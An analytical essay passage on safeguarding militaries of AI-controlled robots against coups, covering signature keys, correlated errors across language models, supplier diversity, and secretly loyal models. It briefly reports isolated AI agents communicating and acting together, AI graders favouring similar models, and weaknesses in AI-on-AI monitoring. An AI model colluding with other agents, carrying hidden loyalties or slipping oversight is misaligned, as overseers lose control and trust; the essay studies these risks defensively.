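Suppose a ruler has 3,000 armed robots. Each accepts an order only with a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The ruler can split the robots into three groups that accept signatures from different keys, and give each key to a different commander. He can also limit what each group may do. One might work only within five kilometres of the palace, and another might be able to shoot at aircraft but not at people. For the most dangerous orders, he can require signatures from two or all three commanders.

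A ruler with robots would not need new barracks or recruits, as Saddam Hussein did when he formed the Special Republican Guard, and could regroup the machines whenever he doubted a commander. He would also avoid the dangerous months when a new guard has angered the army but cannot yet fight. Dismissing commanders would be safer too. Pakistan's generals stayed loyal to Musharraf after his dismissal, but robots would stop accepting a commander's orders as soon as the ruler cancelled that commander's key.

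But anyone who can change the settings can also remove the division. If a single technician can install new software, he can put all 3,000 robots under one commander, and it no longer matters how many signatures an order needs. So changing the settings must require at least as many signatures as giving an order. Engineers could also build some limits into chips that nobody can rewrite, but if the palace group's five-kilometre limit were built in this way, the group could not pursue an enemy any further, even in a war.

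### What a machine would fight for

Separate keys stop a commander from using other groups' robots, but they do not make those robots fight him. If he takes the palace with his own thousand robots and nobody orders the other two groups to intervene, they will stand still. De Bruin's cases suggest that counterweights defeat coups mainly by resisting, and human guards have their own reasons to resist. Their pay, careers and sometimes lives depend on the ruler, and many are proud of their regiment. Copies of an AI model have no pay or careers, and no equivalent reason to resist unless someone builds one in.

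Designers could give the robots a standing order to attack any group that enters the palace without permission. This would work better than a human guard in one respect, because a false radio broadcast can persuade officers to join a coup but would not stop the robots from following their order.

A robot with a standing order to resist coups would still have to recognise one. In Niger in 2023 the plotters were presidential guardsmen, whose presence in the palace was normal. A captured ruler might also sign orders with his own key because someone is threatening his family. A human officer might suspect this from the president's voice, but a robot would detect it only if its designers had prepared it for such a case. Anyone who can update the software can also delete the standing order, whereas plotters have no equivalent way to remove a guardsman's fear of losing his job.

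### How separate groups could fail together

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause makes several safeguards fail at once. In the earlier formula, the chance of such a shared cause set a minimum risk that adding units could not reduce. Machines have no grievances about pay, but they can share other causes of failure.

The most obvious weakness that the three groups of robots could share is the model itself. If all three run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour, a message that deceives one robot will probably deceive the rest. Groups with different models may still make the same mistakes, because those models may have learned from much the same text. The groups may also use the same radio or operating system, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can reach all of them.

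Software updates are another shared cause of failure. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. They belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and many others that had little in common except this supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand, and a coup can be over before such repairs are finished.

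Machines can also fail together when they receive the same false information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) let AI models trade in a simulated market. With neutral news, the models moved the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. The models were then all shown eight comments in every round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of trades that moved the price the right way fell from 100 per cent under neutral news to 68 per cent for the best of the three models and 42 per cent for the worst. Plotters who controlled the information reaching an automated army could try something similar, much as they now seize the broadcaster.

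### Agreement without contact

Rulers forbid contact between commanders because people who cannot talk find it hard to act together, but copies of a model may be able to act together without talking. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models simple tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, a player scored by giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in another by giving a different one.

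| Chance that two players give the same answer | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching scores | 31% | 72% |
| Differing scores | 3.5% | 27% |

Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, and then picked the same obscure thing. More randomness in their answers helped them differ, but people still did better.

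If a coup is a coordination game, as Singh argues, players who can predict one another's choices this well have a large advantage, whether they are joining a plot or resisting one, although naming a city is very different from choosing sides in a coup. A ban on contact may also be hard to enforce. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and acted together.

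### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A ruler could put a different company's model in each group. Whether this makes the groups independent depends on how similar the models are. Researchers have measured this mainly by comparing the models' mistakes. Shared correct answers are weak evidence of similarity, because two good models will agree on most questions anyway.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of results to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

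| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use AI to choose whom to interview. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a model picked at random from the 20 in the study, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' similarity may not explain the whole difference.

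Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which compares two models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49 per cent and would choose the same wrong answer on another 3 per cent, so the expected agreement is 52 per cent. If they agree on 76 per cent, κ is (76 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

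Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding, though the two studies are not fully independent because both used results from the same HuggingFace leaderboard.

A ruler who has one AI watch another also runs the risk that the watcher will overlook faults the two share. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without giving them the correct answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how accurate the graded models were.

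### Nine models, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. If n models' errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If they had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. By a rougher estimate, ten people doing such tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The effective number of forces weights units only by size, so it would count nine equal units as nine even if they were correlated.

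Other tasks have given similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

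For 98.4 per cent of the legal exam questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. If machines judged the lawfulness of orders about as well as these models answered the questions, a majority vote would approve some unlawful orders that a single dissenting model had correctly classified. Giving every model a veto would stop more of these orders, but one mistaken model could then block a lawful order.

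Models from different companies can still be alike. In Kohli's study, the most similar pair came from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and a panel with only one model from each family was worth slightly less than the full panel of nine. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that pairs from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than other pairs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to correct than a checker from the same family did.

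Buyers may do better by directly measuring how similar models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the writings of 38 models in pairs. If two models' texts shrink more together than they would separately, they share patterns. The pairs that differed most by this test had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models' successes and failures on calculation problems were only partly correlated (0.38 to 0.65), so each model could catch some of the others' mistakes.

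### What the test results can say about disobedience

Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that such correlations depend heavily on what researchers mean by independence. Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared from the data Kim and colleagues had used, and some of it became slightly negative. Garg is an author of both papers.

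But researchers usually have to judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the method will count the shared errors as evidence of difficulty instead of similarity between the models. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed hardly correlated until the researchers added models from other companies for comparison. Jo and colleagues cannot yet tell whether the models in the Helm collection are really independent or so alike that the method fails.

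If two guard units misjudge the same situation, the ruler loses both whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the units' models share a flaw, a very different model might help. If the case is hard to judge, as when two officials both claim to be the lawful president, changing suppliers may not be enough.

None of these studies tested whether models would disobey an order together. Shared wrong answers on exams are only a proxy for that. Models that fail the same questions might still take opposite sides in a coup, because developers can train two models with the same knowledge to obey different people. Models that fail different questions might all accept the same forged order. The results are better evidence about honest mistakes than about betrayal. A secret loyalty that one company builds into its model will not appear in a rival's unless the rival copies the model or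 uses it to train its own.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought proposes that states develop military AI with systems from several independent companies, to protect against secret loyalties. How much this helps depends on what the secretly loyal machines do. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. The state can buy all its machines from one supplier or a third from each of three.

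| A coup succeeds if the plotters control | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the machines | 5% | 14% |
| Two thirds | 5% | 0.7% |
| All of them | 5% | 0.01% |

If a third of the machines can take power while the rest stand still, buying from three suppliers nearly triples the risk of a coup. Using three suppliers reduces the risk only if the loyal machines would resist, so the state also has to give them the standing orders described above, and those orders have to work.

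Alternatively, every machine could contain models from all three suppliers and act only when the models agree. A single disloyal supplier would be unable to seize control of any machines, but any of the three could paralyse the army by vetoing its actions. Defence Secretary Hegseth objected to this kind of veto in his dispute with Anthropic.

The suppliers also have to be independent, which is hard to check from outside. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A ministry that bought both for variety might have bought nearly the same model twice. There may also be few suppliers to choose from. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and one company may get so far ahead that a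 country at war will want only its weapons.

### Limits on one person's command

Forethought also proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or would need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges. This would bring back some of the people whom automation removed, each of whom could refuse an order.

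The hard part is deciding how finely to divide the force. If 3,000 machines could take the capital, an army of 90,000 machines would need more than 30 commanders so that none controlled that many, and two or three of them could still combine. The number needed also varies, and a thousand may be enough on a night when the rest are at the front.

A head of state is harder to limit than a general, because he usually commands the whole army by law. If he also appoints the officials who must approve his orders, he can choose people who will approve anything. The two proposals and the software limits differ in how easily someone could undo them.

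| Safeguard | Who could undo it | How long it would take | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Whoever awards the contracts | Years, as new machines replace old ones | Rival companies and the legislature |
| Approval by several officials | Whoever appoints them | Days | The officials he dismisses |
| A veto for judges | Whoever can replace or ignore the judges | Days to years | The courts and the public |
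| Separate keys and area limits | Whoever can install software | Minutes | Perhaps only a few technicians |

A person who controls the software could also bypass the officials and judges by removing the requirement for their approval. A would-be dictator might be able to merge two automated armies within hours, whereas Sudan's rulers could not merge two human ones in years. The safeguard that involves physical machines would take the longest to undo.

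Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives reasons to think they would still help. Officials who share control of the machines would lose power if the leader took that control back, so they have a reason to resist. A government also cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own. Many leaders may seize power only if it looks easy, so a safeguard that a determined leader could remove might still deter a less determined one. These arguments are strongest where courts and a legislature can already oppose the leader, and Forethought wrote its safeguards for democracies.

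### The ruler's own version

A dictator could adopt nearly all of these safeguards to protect himself. He would buy from several companies so that no single developer could turn the whole army against him. He would let no general command enough machines for a coup, and he would require several signatures on any order that moved machines near the palace. He would exempt only himself, by keeping a key that overrides everyone else's and choosing who installs the updates.

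Buying from several suppliers could help a ruler misuse his automated forces because, as with human forces, he needs only one unit that will fire on a crowd. If the same training had taught every machine to refuse unlawful orders, none of them would do so.

From outside, the ruler's automated army might look just like one restrained by a constitution. Both could have three suppliers, separate keys and rules about signatures. Asking, as Madison did, who appoints and who pays would still reveal some of the difference. An inspector would also have to ask who can change the software, and whether the ruler needs anyone's consent to change it.
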